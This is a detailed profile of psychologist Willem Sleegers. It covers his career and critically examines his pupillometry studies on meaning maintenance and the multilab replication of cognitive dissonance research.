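# Willem Sleegers: work in social psychology, research methods and public opinion surveys

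## Career from Tilburg University to Rethink Priorities and Statistics Netherlands

Willem Sleegers is a Dutch social psychologist and research methodologist. He earned his doctorate at Tilburg University and became an assistant professor there. In 2021 he joined the survey team of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the effective altruism movement. By autumn 2025 he described himself as a methodologist at Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office. He studies how people react to events that contradict their expectations, cognitive dissonance (the discomfort said to arise when a person's actions and attitudes conflict), and public opinion on subjects such as artificial intelligence. He also wrote tidystats, software that saves the output of statistical tests in an organised file and inserts it into a manuscript.

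### Tilburg University

Published biographies of Sleegers start with his doctorate. His entry in *Our Team*, the staff biographies Rethink Priorities had online in 2024, lists a doctorate from Tilburg University and no earlier degree.

The dissertation belongs to a line of psychology called meaning maintenance, which studies how people react to meaning violations. These are experiences that contradict what a person expects, such as a wrongly coloured playing card or an undeserved misfortune. According to the theory, people then try to restore a sense of order. They may reinterpret the event or affirm an unrelated value, and psychologists call both reactions compensation. Sleegers studied the role of arousal, the activation of the body by the nervous system, in this process, and measured changes in pupil size (pupillometry) as an indirect sign of it.

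He defended the dissertation cum laude (with distinction) on 29 September 2017, according to *Cum laude dissertation defense*, an entry in Tilburg University's research portal. The portal files the distinction under "Honorary degree", which is misleading because an honorary degree does not require a dissertation.

Eleven weeks later, on 15 December, he received the dissertation prize of ASPO, the Dutch association of social psychologists, at its conference (Tilburg University, *ASPO dissertation prize 2017*). He also presented the dissertation there in a talk titled *Meaning and pupillometry: The role of arousal in meaning maintenance* (Sleegers, 2017).

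Sleegers then appears as an assistant professor in Tilburg's department of social psychology. He listed his interests on the university's staff page as false beliefs, physiological measures and experimental design. The last two concern research methods, an interest also reflected in his work on packages for the statistical language R. R Observatory's *Willem Sleegers*, which tracks these packages, dates his presence on R's public archive to October 2017, the month after his defence, and records him updating tidystats as recently as June 2026.

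Sleegers continued to work with Tilburg colleagues after he moved to Rethink Priorities. One of them is Bastian Jaeger, an assistant professor whose research includes the accuracy of first impressions, according to Tilburg University's *dr. Bastian Jaeger*. In 2024 Jaeger, Sleegers and three other researchers published a paper in the *European Journal of Personality*, which Tilburg University's *Publications Department of Social Psychology* lists as *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces*. In an announcement that Sleegers shared on Bluesky, the team said they tested how accurately people judge a stranger's personality from a photograph of the face, and whether people know how accurate they are. This awareness matters in practice because employers who don't realize they read faces badly will act on their mistaken impressions.

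### The move to Rethink Priorities

In a review of its year, Rethink Priorities (2021) listed Sleegers as a senior behavioral scientist, one of 14 people it had hired since January. The organisation started in 2018. By November 2021 it had 28 staff and expected to spend about $2.1 million that year.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and explicit reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. They fund work on causes such as global poverty, animal welfare and risks to humanity's future. Rethink Priorities supplies research to funders and other decision-makers in the movement. It described itself as "an EA research organization" when its staff took questions from the public in November 2021.

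The tie was financial as well as intellectual. In those answers, Rethink Priorities staff guessed that only 2% to 5% of that year's funding came from outside the movement, and one of them wrote that almost all new colleagues came from inside it. A later self-description, on the organization's staff page in April 2026, omits the label but describes a "think-and-do tank" looking for "tractable and neglected opportunities for impact". "Tractable" and "neglected" are standard effective altruist terms for problems that are solvable and that few others work on.

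Rethink Priorities said it hired Sleegers and Jamie Elsey because requests for public opinion surveys were growing and it needed more people to analyse regular projects such as the EA Survey, its survey of the movement's members. Elsey had trained as a clinical psychologist and held a doctorate from the University of Amsterdam. The two joined David Moss, who led the research, and the economist David Reinstein in a team of four. The organisation hoped to raise $5,435,000 by the end of 2022 and earmarked $1,275,000 of that, almost a quarter, for surveys and research on the movement. Movement research had taken up 8% of staff time in 2021.

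Sleegers plausibly moved to Rethink Priorities because he shared its causes, but this is an inference, since neither the announcement nor his later staff biography gives a reason in his own words. The biography describes his interests as covering "everything EA, with a particular interest in animal welfare", and in 2021 the organisation spent 61% of its working time on farmed and wild animals. On Bluesky, he reposted news from a society for the psychology of relations between humans and animals, and in February 2024 he advertised two research jobs on the psychology of effective altruism and global catastrophe.

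In the new job, unlike in a university post, clients set the research questions. Rethink Priorities staff said in 2021 that a typical client was an organisation that was planning public outreach and wanted to know which message would be received best. Other clients wanted to know how much support a policy had, and whether that support held when the wording or approach changed. The team had run around 30 such projects since the organisation's founding, each with one to seven surveys, but had published very little of this work. The EA Survey and a companion survey of local groups were almost the only projects to appear on the movement's online forum, and the rest went to the clients. If that pattern held in later years, Sleegers's published studies are a small part of his work there.

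### Experiments and opinion surveys

Researchers use laboratory experiments to test whether one thing causes another. They randomly assign participants to two groups, do something to only one group, and compare the results. In a test of meaning violation, for instance, half of the participants might see ordinary playing cards and the other half cards with red spades, while a camera tracks their pupils. Because the assignment is random, any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. If the groups' pupils differ by more than chance would explain, the cards are the likely cause. Researchers estimate the effect by subtracting one group's average from the other's.

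The participants in such an experiment may all be psychology students. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but the effect could be larger or smaller in other people.

The same sample would be close to worthless for an opinion survey. A survey describes a population. The researcher asks questions without changing anything and reports a share or an average, such as the percentage of adults who favour a ban on cages for hens. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the respondents resemble the population. The classic way to get a close match is to use a probability sample, in which researchers select people at random and everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. Someone with a selection probability of 1 in 1,000 then counts for 1,000 people, and someone with a probability of 1 in 500 counts for 500. Refusals can bias the result, because people who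 decline to answer may think differently from those who agree. Researchers partly correct for this with survey weighting, which adjusts the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

Both methods use chance, an experiment to decide who gets which treatment and a survey to decide who takes part. But a sample large enough for a poll can be too small to compare the effects of two messages. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question and opinion is evenly split, the margin of error on the overall percentage is about 3 points either way. If the researcher instead shows one message to 500 of them and another to the remaining 500, the margin on the difference between the two groups is about 6 points.

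A survey also leaves open which way causation runs. If people who eat a lot of meat express less concern for farm animals, their diet may have reduced their concern, or people with little concern may eat more meat. Unlike a pupil measurement, a survey also depends on what people are able to report about themselves. In August 2024, Sleegers asked on Bluesky whether there were good replications or reviews of *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic 1970s paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little insight into the causes of their own judgements.

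Sleegers's work still involved experiments after he moved to Rethink Priorities in 2021. His job description covered "attitude assessments and attitude change", and while a survey can assess attitudes, showing that something changed them takes an experiment. Researchers can place an experiment inside a questionnaire by showing respondents different texts at random, which is how message tests usually work. Rethink Priorities' *Surveys and Data Analysis* lists both polling attitudes on issues such as artificial intelligence and testing which messages produce the most support for a cause. The main things Sleegers gave up were the laboratory, with its physiological equipment, and an academic's freedom to choose the question.

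### Statistics Netherlands and the present post

Statistics Netherlands (Centraal Bureau voor de Statistiek, or CBS) has supplied the country's official figures since 1899. In *Edition 2021* (2021), it reported about 600 statistical surveys a year and some 2,000 staff in The Hague, Heerlen and the Caribbean island of Bonaire. Much of its output consists of totals and averages, such as the unemployment rate by region. Van den Brakel (2019) explained in the Dutch magazine *STAtOR* that the office takes what data it can from existing registers and collects much of the rest through probability samples. For some surveys, interviewers visit people at home after a letter announcing the visit.

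A methodologist at a statistics office works on whom to sample, how to ask the questions, and how to turn the answers into an estimate. This work is a natural fit for someone with Sleegers's interests. It is further from the dissertation than the work at Rethink Priorities was, because official statistics mostly describe a population and seldom test a theory about the mind.

Sleegers himself reports that he works at Statistics Netherlands. In mid-November 2025, his Bluesky profile gave his position as "Methodologist at Statistics Netherlands", followed by the name of Tilburg University, and his latest reposts included a notice from the office on how to recognise its interviewers.

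The Rethink Priorities staff page listed him as a senior behavioral scientist in March 2025 and still did in November, the month of the Bluesky profile. By April 2026 his name had been removed, while Moss and Elsey were still listed. People tend to update their own profiles sooner than a former employer updates a staff list, so the most likely explanation is that he had already changed jobs by November and the page was out of date. He may also have held both posts for a while. Neither the profile nor the staff page gives a starting date for the new job, and the page may already have been out of date in March.

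Faunalytics' *Willem Sleegers*, a profile on the website of a research organisation for animal advocates, still placed him at Rethink Priorities in August 2026. Rethink Priorities had taken him off its list at least four months earlier, so the profile seems not to have been updated. The Bluesky profile is also a year old now, so Statistics Netherlands is his latest known employer but is not confirmed as his current one.

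Sleegers remained connected with Tilburg University after his 2021 move, though sources describe his position differently. Faunalytics described him as a former assistant professor who "continues to be affiliated" with the department. The university's staff page still listed him as an assistant professor in April 2024, more than two years after Rethink Priorities had announced his arrival.

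## Experiments on violated expectations and bodily arousal

At Tilburg, Sleegers ran laboratory experiments that tested parts of the meaning maintenance model, a theory that his co-author Travis Proulx had helped create. Ilja van Beest, also of Tilburg, was the third author of these experiments. Proulx and two colleagues published the first overview of the model in 2006. Sleegers built on a fuller account, *The Five “A”s of Meaning Maintenance* (Proulx and Inzlicht, 2012).

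### The meaning maintenance model

Proulx and Inzlicht define meaning as expected relationships. People expect snow to be cold, hearts to be red and good things to happen to good people. The model predicts that when an experience breaks such an expectation, this meaning violation raises unpleasant arousal, the arousal drives the person to compensate, and compensating brings the arousal back down.

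People can compensate in several ways. In a 1949 experiment, people who saw a black two of hearts often reported a two of spades, bending the experience to fit the expectation (assimilation). They could instead have concluded that someone had tampered with the deck (accommodation). According to the model, affirming an unrelated value can also bring relief, because every meaning violation produces the same kind of arousal and any source of meaning should relieve it. A miscoloured playing card could therefore make people defend their moral beliefs more firmly.

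Many researchers have recorded bodily arousal after violated expectations. In one example, people's blood vessels narrowed when they met an Asian experimenter with a southern American accent. Evidence that this arousal drives compensation is rarer and mostly indirect. In one experiment, Proulx and a colleague exposed people to an anomaly they didn't consciously notice and gave them a placebo pill. People who believed the pill caused arousal did not affirm a moral belief afterward, while the others did. Presumably, those who didn't blamed the pill for how they felt and had no need to compensate. However, the researchers inferred the arousal from people's behavior and did not measure it.

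People also rarely report feeling bad. Proulx and Inzlicht wrote that they had never recorded conscious negative feelings after meaning violations in their own work. The claim that the arousal is unpleasant therefore depends heavily on bodily measures.

In *The comfort of approach*, a literature review, Sleegers and Proulx (2015) used two systems from neuropsychology to propose how compensation might bring relief. The behavioural inhibition system halts what a person is doing and makes them tense and watchful, and the behavioural approach system gets them moving towards a goal again. In their account, a meaning violation triggers inhibition, and people escape it by pursuing something they value. They thought the comfort came from the pursuit itself, so it mattered little whether people turned to religion, politics or a private ideal. They expected people with high self-esteem to make the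 switch more easily and neurotic people to stay inhibited for longer.

Sleegers and Proulx's best evidence for relief came from a study in which people with more approach-related brain activity at rest later showed weaker brain responses to conflict and error. Because the researchers measured approach before the errors, the study could not show that approach reduces existing arousal. Sleegers and Proulx acknowledged this and added that no published study had yet followed people through the whole process from violated expectation to relief.

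### Measuring arousal through the pupil

Two muscles in the iris control the size of the pupil. The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, activates the muscle that widens the pupil and inhibits the one that narrows it. Pupil size also tracks activity in the locus coeruleus, which is the brain's main source of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in stress, attention and memory. If the pupil widens while the light stays constant, arousal is a likely cause.

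A pupil measures about 3 mm in ordinary light, and the average differences in Sleegers's experiments were a few hundredths of a millimetre. To detect them, he and his colleagues repeated the event dozens of times per person, subtracted the pupil size just before each event, and ignored the first half second, when the eye is still adjusting to the new image. The experiments use playing cards and trivia because these can be repeated many times, while a reminder of death would not produce a fresh reaction 80 times.

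Pupillometry also avoids electrodes, which may themselves make people tense. In 1983 the psychologists Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found that people changed their attitude after arguing against their own view, but the effect disappeared in a follow-up with electrodes on the skin. Croyle and Cooper suspected that participants had blamed the equipment for their arousal, much as others had blamed the placebo pill. Sleegers, Proulx and van Beest (2021), in *Pupillometry and Hindsight Bias*, suggested that this could be one reason why so few researchers had linked arousal to compensation. Their eye tracker was built into what looked like a normal computer monitor and did not restrain the head.

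Obtrusive equipment does not always interfere, though. The review by Sleegers and Proulx describes an experiment in which people lay in a brain scanner and had to argue that it was comfortable. Activity in brain areas associated with conflict and distress predicted how much their attitude then changed. The experiment measured brain activity rather than bodily arousal, but a scanner is much harder to ignore than a pair of electrodes.

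### Playing cards and extreme beliefs

Sleegers, Proulx and van Beest (2015), in *Extremism reduces conflict arousal and increases values affirmation*, used playing cards with reversed colours. The anomalous cards widened people's pupils, although participants did not notice anything odd about them, according to Reiss, Klackl and colleagues (2019) in *Strength of socio-political attitudes moderates electrophysiological responses to perceptual anomalies*. The pupils of people with extreme political beliefs, whether liberal or conservative, widened less. These people also affirmed an unrelated value more strongly, but the strength of their affirmation was not related to their pupil response. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of participants.

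If arousal drives compensation, as the model holds, people with less arousal should compensate less, but here they compensated more. Sleegers and colleagues explained this through the two systems from the review. They proposed that extreme beliefs dampen the inhibition system, which produces the arousal, and separately strengthen the approach system, which produces the affirmation. The explanation is coherent, but it allows affirmation to occur without the arousal that was supposed to cause it. A researcher who finds more affirmation after a meaning violation can therefore no longer conclude that arousal was responsible.

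Reiss and colleagues, including Proulx, followed up the card study by recording electrical brain activity. They showed 98 people only normal cards and 93 people a mixture of normal and reversed cards. They expected people with strong attitudes to suppress attention to the reversed cards, and looked for this in alpha waves, which tend to be stronger when the brain is suppressing visual input. The prediction held (p = .034). Among people with strong attitudes, alpha power before each card was higher in the group that saw reversed cards, while among moderates the two groups did not differ.

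The follow-up is weaker support than it may seem. If moderates react more to anomalies, as the pupil measurements suggested, their brains should also have responded more after a reversed card appeared. Reiss and colleagues found no such pattern in three of the four brain responses they examined and a marginal effect in the opposite direction in the fourth. Their measure of extremity is also odd, because it was based on distance from the sample's average ethnocentrism score, which was only 2.08 on a six-point scale. A student who scored 3.5, the middle of the scale, would have counted as more extreme than one who scored 2.

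### Feedback on misconceptions

The next experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias and Misconceptions* (Sleegers, Proulx and van Beest, 2019), used beliefs instead of cards. It showed 51 psychology students 100 popular misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brain. The students judged each statement true or false and rated how certain they were, how important the statement was to them and how much fun they found it. The average of these ratings measured their commitment. They then saw the words "Your answer is...", followed by "correct", "partly correct", "partly incorrect" or "incorrect", which the computer chose at random. On average, the students judged 68% of the misconceptions to be true.

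Mean dilation was 0.053 mm after "correct", 0.054 mm after "partly correct", 0.072 mm after "partly incorrect" and 0.087 mm after "incorrect". The difference between the two kinds of positive feedback could easily be due to chance (p = .70), but "partly incorrect" differed reliably from each of the other three.

Sleegers and colleagues saw this as confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already believes. People's pupils responded to "partly correct" as they did to "correct", even though a partly correct answer is also partly incorrect and the two phrases should logically be equally unsettling. "Partly incorrect" also produced less dilation than "incorrect", which the researchers took as a sign that people had partly treated even this feedback as confirmation.

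The means support only half of that reading. If pupils respond in proportion to how wrong people think they are, an unbiased person's response to mixed feedback should be roughly 0.070 mm, halfway between the means for "correct" and "incorrect". The mean for "partly incorrect", 0.072 mm, is almost exactly at that midpoint, so any sign of bias comes from "partly correct" alone.

A simpler explanation is that people reacted to the words themselves. "Incorrect" may be alarming and "correct" not, and "partly" may soften the alarm. "Partly" would then reduce the response to "incorrect" but not to "correct", which predicts all four means without assuming that people interpreted feedback in favour of a belief. The explanation needs this softening effect, because "partly incorrect" produced less dilation than "incorrect" (p = .002).

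Sleegers and colleagues considered a related idea, that people give more weight to negative information. They rejected it because both kinds of mixed feedback should then have produced more pupil dilation than "correct". This argument assumes that people see something negative in "partly correct", and they may not. The researchers concede that the wording may have made the mixed feedback less ambiguous than intended.

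When people were least committed to their answers, their pupils dilated about as much after "incorrect" as after "correct". When they were most committed, their pupils dilated 0.066 mm more after "incorrect". So the word "incorrect" is not arousing in itself, and people reacted to it because it contradicted something they cared about. A confirmation bias should also grow with commitment, but the experiment found no sign that commitment changed how people responded to mixed feedback compared with clear feedback (p = .38). The study is therefore good evidence that disagreement with a valued belief widens the pupil, but weak evidence for confirmation bias. Feedback such as "half right, half wrong" would be a fairer test of the bias, because it favours neither word.

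### Pupil size and hindsight bias

Neither the card study nor the misconceptions study had shown that people with more arousal compensate more. For the 2021 paper, Sleegers and colleagues needed a form of compensation they could measure many times per person. They chose hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after the fact that one "knew it all along". In their view, people assimilate a surprise when they remember an earlier guess as closer to the truth than it was.

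Students first answered 80 factual questions with a number (100 questions in the second study). They then saw each question again, followed by the correct answer, while the eye tracker recorded their pupils. Immediately afterwards they had to report what they had originally answered. The score is the shift in the answer divided by the distance to the truth:

hindsight score = (recalled answer − first answer) / (correct answer − first answer)

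If a student first answered 30, the correct answer was 40 and the student later recalled answering 37, the score is 7/10 = 0.7. A student who correctly recalled 30 scores 0. Recalling 45 gives 1.5, an overcorrection, and recalling 28 gives −0.2, a move away from the truth. The main analysis left out scores above 1 or below 0. It also left out questions that students first answered correctly, for which the score would require dividing by zero.

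Pupils widened more when students learned that they had been wrong, in both studies. The link between pupil size and hindsight bias was much less clear:

| | Trials analysed | Slope (95% interval) | p, standard model | p, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (N = 44) | 1,808 | 0.098 (0.032 to 0.16) | .0034 | .053 |
| Study 2 (N = 50) | 2,069 | 0.059 (−0.005 to 0.12) | .07 | .183 |
| Both studies | 3,877 | 0.078 (0.036 to 0.13) | < .001 | .021 |

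The two models give different results because the scores don't fit the bell curve that the standard model assumes around its predictions. Students recalled their answer exactly on about 80% of the analysed trials in the first study and 75% in the second, so most scores were 0 and the rest were spread up to 1. The robust model gives less weight to outlying observations, which makes it the safer choice here. Under that model, neither study's result was significant on its own.

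Pooling combines two weak results in the same direction. The robust t values, which express each effect relative to its uncertainty, were 1.93 and 1.34. Combining them with a textbook formula, (1.93 + 1.34)/√2, gives 2.31, almost the same as the 2.32 from the pooled model. If pupil size and hindsight bias were unrelated, a result at least this strong would occur about 2% of the time. This is some evidence of an association, but it is not a replication, because the second study, which was meant to replicate the first, did not find the effect by itself.

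Even the 2% is probably a little generous, because the models gave each student and each question a separate baseline but assumed that the link between pupil size and hindsight bias was equally strong in everyone. If the link varies from person to person, the true uncertainty is larger. The effect is also small. If the pupil measurements are in millimetres, as in the 2019 study, a pupil 0.1 mm wider was associated with a hindsight score only 0.008 higher.

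Pooling also can't show that arousal caused the bias, because nobody manipulated arousal. Ordinary forgetting is a serious rival explanation. Someone who guessed and then forgot the guess might later name a number on either side of it. The analysis dropped the shifts away from the truth but kept most of those towards it, so some of the apparent hindsight bias may be random error. Each study had about 44 shifts away from the truth for every 100 towards it. If random errors go both ways equally often, up to 44% of the apparent bias was forgetting. Pupils also widen with mental effort, so a hard question could produce both a wide pupil and a poorly remembered answer.

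In response to the memory objection, Sleegers and colleagues wrote that earlier research mostly traces hindsight bias to biased reconstruction rather than to damaged memory. They also ran analyses that scored shifts away from the truth as 0, but this still counts random errors only when they go toward the truth.

Learning could produce the same pattern. A surprising answer may replace the original guess in memory without any urge to relieve discomfort. Direct evidence for this is mixed. *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information* (2022) tested whether the pupil's response to a surprising outcome predicts later memory of it. The first experiment found no such effect, but in the second, larger pupil responses went with better memory the more an outcome violated expectations (p = .027).

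### Surprise or discomfort

Sleegers and his co-authors acknowledged that pupil size, the measure used in all these experiments, shows arousal but not whether it feels bad, because pupils widen in response to pleasant pictures as well as unpleasant ones. In 2019 Sleegers and colleagues wrote that they could not conclude that participants had felt bad after negative feedback. Two years later, they called unpleasant arousal the plausible interpretation, because other studies had found that people at first dislike both surprise and being told they are wrong.

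Later pupil research has mostly confirmed that violated expectations produce arousal, at least in adults. Proulx et al. (2017), with Sleegers as a co-author, found that faces that violated expectations widened the pupil earlier than neutral or negative faces did. In *Eye Tracking Insights Into Movement Preparation and Execution* (2026), participants watched a virtual hand that sometimes moved differently than a cue had led them to expect, and their pupils were clearly larger when it did. Results in babies are less consistent. A 2025 study of infants aged 9 to 10 months, *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, found no clear evidence that the effect holds across domains.

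But some of this work offers an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. The experiments in *Modality-general sensitivity of pupil responses to regularity violations* (2026) used sequences of sounds and images. Pupils widened when a regular pattern broke down but not when one emerged, and the researchers concluded that the pupil reflects a reset of the brain's model of what comes next. A person can revise a prediction without being upset, and a reset seems more likely than distress when nobody consciously notices a reversed card.

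In their 2021 paper, Sleegers and colleagues did not test the last step of the chain, in which compensation lowers arousal. They proposed showing participants the correct answers a second time. If hindsight bias brings relief, participants who had shifted their answers most should now show the smallest pupil response. But learning would produce the same result, because an answer they have learned no longer surprises them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure whether people feel better, or give some of them a way to compensate that teaches them nothing about the answer, such as affirming an unrelated value.

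## Testing cognitive dissonance and building statistics software

People expect their actions to match their attitudes, so arguing for a policy they oppose breaks an expectation, much as seeing a miscoloured playing card does. Psychologists have studied such conflicts since Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In Festinger's account, two related thoughts that contradict each other, such as "I care about animals" and "I eat meat", cause discomfort, which pushes the person to change one of them. Since people can't undo what they have done, they often change the attitude.

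### Induced compliance

*Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a famous early test from 1959. Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell the next participant that a boring task was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who got $20, presumably because $20, unlike $1, was a good enough reason to lie.

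Later researchers varied choice instead of money, in a version psychologists call induced compliance. Everyone writes an essay against their own view, but the experimenter tells only one group that they are free to refuse. The other group can tell themselves they had to write it, so the group given a choice should feel more dissonance and move their attitude further towards what they wrote.

The first experiment in Croyle and Cooper's 1983 paper is a typical example. They asked students about a ban on alcohol on campus and, one to three weeks later, invited only opponents of the ban to take part. Ten students wrote in favour of the ban after hearing that they could refuse, ten wrote in favour with little choice, and ten freely wrote against it. All 30 then gave their opinion again. The first group's attitudes had changed far more than those of the other two.

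The effect size was d = 2.40, meaning the averages were 2.4 standard deviations apart. For comparison, men and women differ in height by about 2 standard deviations. The usual effect of induced compliance was 0.81 in one meta-analysis and 0.51 in another, so the 1983 figure is probably much too high, as results from very small samples often are.

### The replication in 39 labs

For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 labs, 19 countries and 14 languages. David Vaidis, of the University of Toulouse, and Sleegers shared first authorship and coordinated the labs. Both worked on the design and analysis, and Sleegers also worked on the software and graphs. The journal received the manuscript in June 2020 and accepted the final version in October 2023, so Sleegers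 finished the project after moving to Rethink Priorities.

The study was a registered report, which means the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the labs collected any data. This stops researchers from switching to whichever analysis looks best and journals from rejecting a study because its result is disappointing. The team's simulations showed that 1,760 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting all the predicted differences, even if freedom to refuse had an effect of only 0.20.

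The researchers kept the before-and-after measurement and the two control groups, their main reasons for choosing this experiment, but changed other parts. Writing in favour of one's own view may strengthen it, so the second control group wrote about a neutral subject instead. After a pretest of 15 topics, most labs used a rise in tuition fees. The lab in Bergen used harder exams, and one in Iran used classes at 6 a.m.

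In the lab, students read that a university committee was considering the fee rise and wanted arguments in favour of it. They then called the experimenter, who told those in the low-choice group to begin. In the other two groups, the experimenter said that taking part was voluntary ("it's completely up to you"), asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. The experimenter did not know whether a student in these two groups would write about fees or something neutral. Students had up to five minutes to write, and then rated the fee rise.

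| Average rating | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy after (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
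| Conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

After exclusions, 3,822 students remained for the comparison of final attitudes. The comparison of attitude change used the 2,724 who had also answered the earlier survey.

Freedom to refuse made no significant difference. Its effect was d = −0.03 on final attitudes (95% interval −0.10 to 0.04) and 0.02 on attitude change (−0.07 to 0.11). The study was large enough to make an effect much above 0.1 (about a fifth of a point on the nine-point scale) unlikely. The students noticed the difference in freedom (d = 0.77), but it didn't make them feel more uncomfortable or change their attitudes more. This contradicts both steps of the prediction, that freedom would increase discomfort and that the discomfort would change attitudes.

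Students who argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote a neutral essay (d = 0.26), and their attitudes had changed more (d = 0.31), but they still firmly opposed it. The neutral group also shifted by almost half a point, so arguing for the policy accounted for only about half of the other group's shift.

### What could explain the shift

This second result fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency alone is enough to produce dissonance. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said the result "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory". The journal article is more cautious and discusses two rival explanations.

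One is self-perception, the idea that people work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour. Vaidis and colleagues argue against it because the students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, and self-perception involves no such feelings. But self-perception doesn't rule out those feelings. The missing effect of choice is a better argument against self-perception, because people should learn less about their attitudes from something they were told to do than from something they chose.

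The other explanation is self-persuasion. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find a few of them convincing. This requires neither freedom nor discomfort, so it predicts the main results at least as well as dissonance does. The discomfort shows that writing the essay was unpleasant, but not that the unpleasantness changed anyone's mind. Among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse were less favourable to the policy afterwards. This doesn't refute dissonance, since the firmest opponents may have felt worst and changed their minds least, and students who had already changed their attitude may have felt relieved by the time they answered. The studies of pupil size similarly provided good evidence of arousal but little evidence that it drives compensation.

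### The critics and the reply

Three groups of psychologists published commentaries, and Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered them in *When Replication Fails*. In the most serious objection, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice group's average rating of freedom was close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and both groups would have changed their attitudes for the same reason.

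In response, Sleegers and colleagues collected 61 studies that had measured perceived choice. In nine of them, the low-choice groups felt even freer, and the original researchers had interpreted all nine as support for the theory. (The reply gives this as 6.34% of the studies, but nine out of 61 is about 15%.) But Sleegers and colleagues can't rely heavily on these nine studies, because they argue elsewhere in the reply that studies of this kind are too small to trust.

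The replication data provide a better answer. If dissonance grows with freedom, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have produced at least some difference in attitude. The objection holds only if dissonance appears at full strength once felt freedom passes some threshold. Even then, ratings in the low-choice group varied widely (standard deviation 2.78), so many students must have felt quite unfree. They should have lowered the group's average attitude change, unless the threshold was very low.

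Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by comparing students according to how free they said they felt instead of which group they were in. Those who argued for the policy changed their attitude only if they reported high freedom. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this is a correlation and that nobody had planned the analysis in advance. Students with strong views may have felt less free to write the essay and also been less likely to change their minds. The experiment supports Sleegers and colleagues on this point. The reminder that students could refuse made them feel much freer, so it should have increased attitude change if feeling free was the cause, but there was no such increase.

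Pauer and colleagues also suggested that people now feel free by default, because consent forms and cookie banners constantly ask for their agreement. Sleegers and colleagues were sympathetic to the idea that laboratories have changed, but noted that researchers have kept publishing studies with similar procedures. If Pauer and colleagues are right, the old findings could be true, but the method would still need to change.

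Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones raised several smaller objections:

- **The pandemic.** Students may have blamed masks and other precautions for their discomfort, and so felt no need to change their attitude. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people were used to the precautions by then, and that the same mistake should have removed the difference between the essays. The second point holds only if dissonance caused that difference. If students simply persuaded themselves, the source of their discomfort wouldn't matter.
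- **A nervous experimenter.** One training video showed an experimenter who seemed tense. With 39 labs and no significant variation in the effects between them, this can't explain much.
- **Long essays.** Some studies suggest that short statements work better. But the students wrote for no more than five minutes, and Croyle and Cooper had also asked for several arguments.
- **The filler task.** Students did an unrelated task first, which may have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this would affect both choice groups equally. That misses the point, because something that removes dissonance from both groups also removes the difference between them. Their other answer is better. If a short task is enough to remove the effect, dissonance should hardly ever appear in daily life, where people are almost always in the middle of something.

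A separate preprint, *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, criticised the team for sending the materials to 39 labs without first checking that they worked. Sleegers and colleagues do not address this in their reply. The team had pretested the essay topics, and experts had reviewed the design, but the article reports no trial run of the whole procedure. A trial run could have shown that the low-choice students felt moderately free, and the team could then have strengthened the instruction. However, adjusting the procedure until the attitude effect appeared would have biased the test. The piloting objection is therefore still valid, but mainly as part of the objection about choice.

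The strongest part of the reply is its survey of earlier research. Across 104 studies that used the essay method, the average group had about 17 people, excluding the replication. None of the earlier studies was preregistered, and only two had public data. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (d = 0.43). With 17 per group, the chance is about 23%, so many such studies should fail to detect an effect. If few published studies report failures, probably either researchers left failures unpublished or the true effects are much larger than usual. The replication makes such large effects hard to believe.

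None of this disproves cognitive dissonance, as Sleegers and colleagues agree, because they tested only one method. Buttlar and colleagues, who include Vaidis, recommend studying dissonance in other ways, such as by examining the conflict people feel between caring about animals and eating them, an effect that has held up in a registered replication.

### Open data and later work

The team put its materials, analysis code and data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. It first released one third of the data for the complete set of measures, including those the article did not analyse, and promised the rest within four years of publication, by early 2028. Other researchers can look for patterns in the first third, preregister a prediction, and test it on data they have not seen.

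*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a planned follow-up of this kind, a reanalysis of data from 3,822 participants in 18 countries. Its abstract still has blanks where the results should go. The researchers expect stronger effects among people who see themselves as independent of others, and in more individualistic countries. An average effect of zero could hide such differences, although the similar results across labs make large differences between countries unlikely.

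The wider argument about failed replications continued in 2025, when Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and three colleagues published recommendations for laboratory experiments. *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods*, a response on the Replication Index blog, argues that defenders of older findings often blame failed replications on messy methods without judging the original studies as strictly.

### Copying numbers with tidystats

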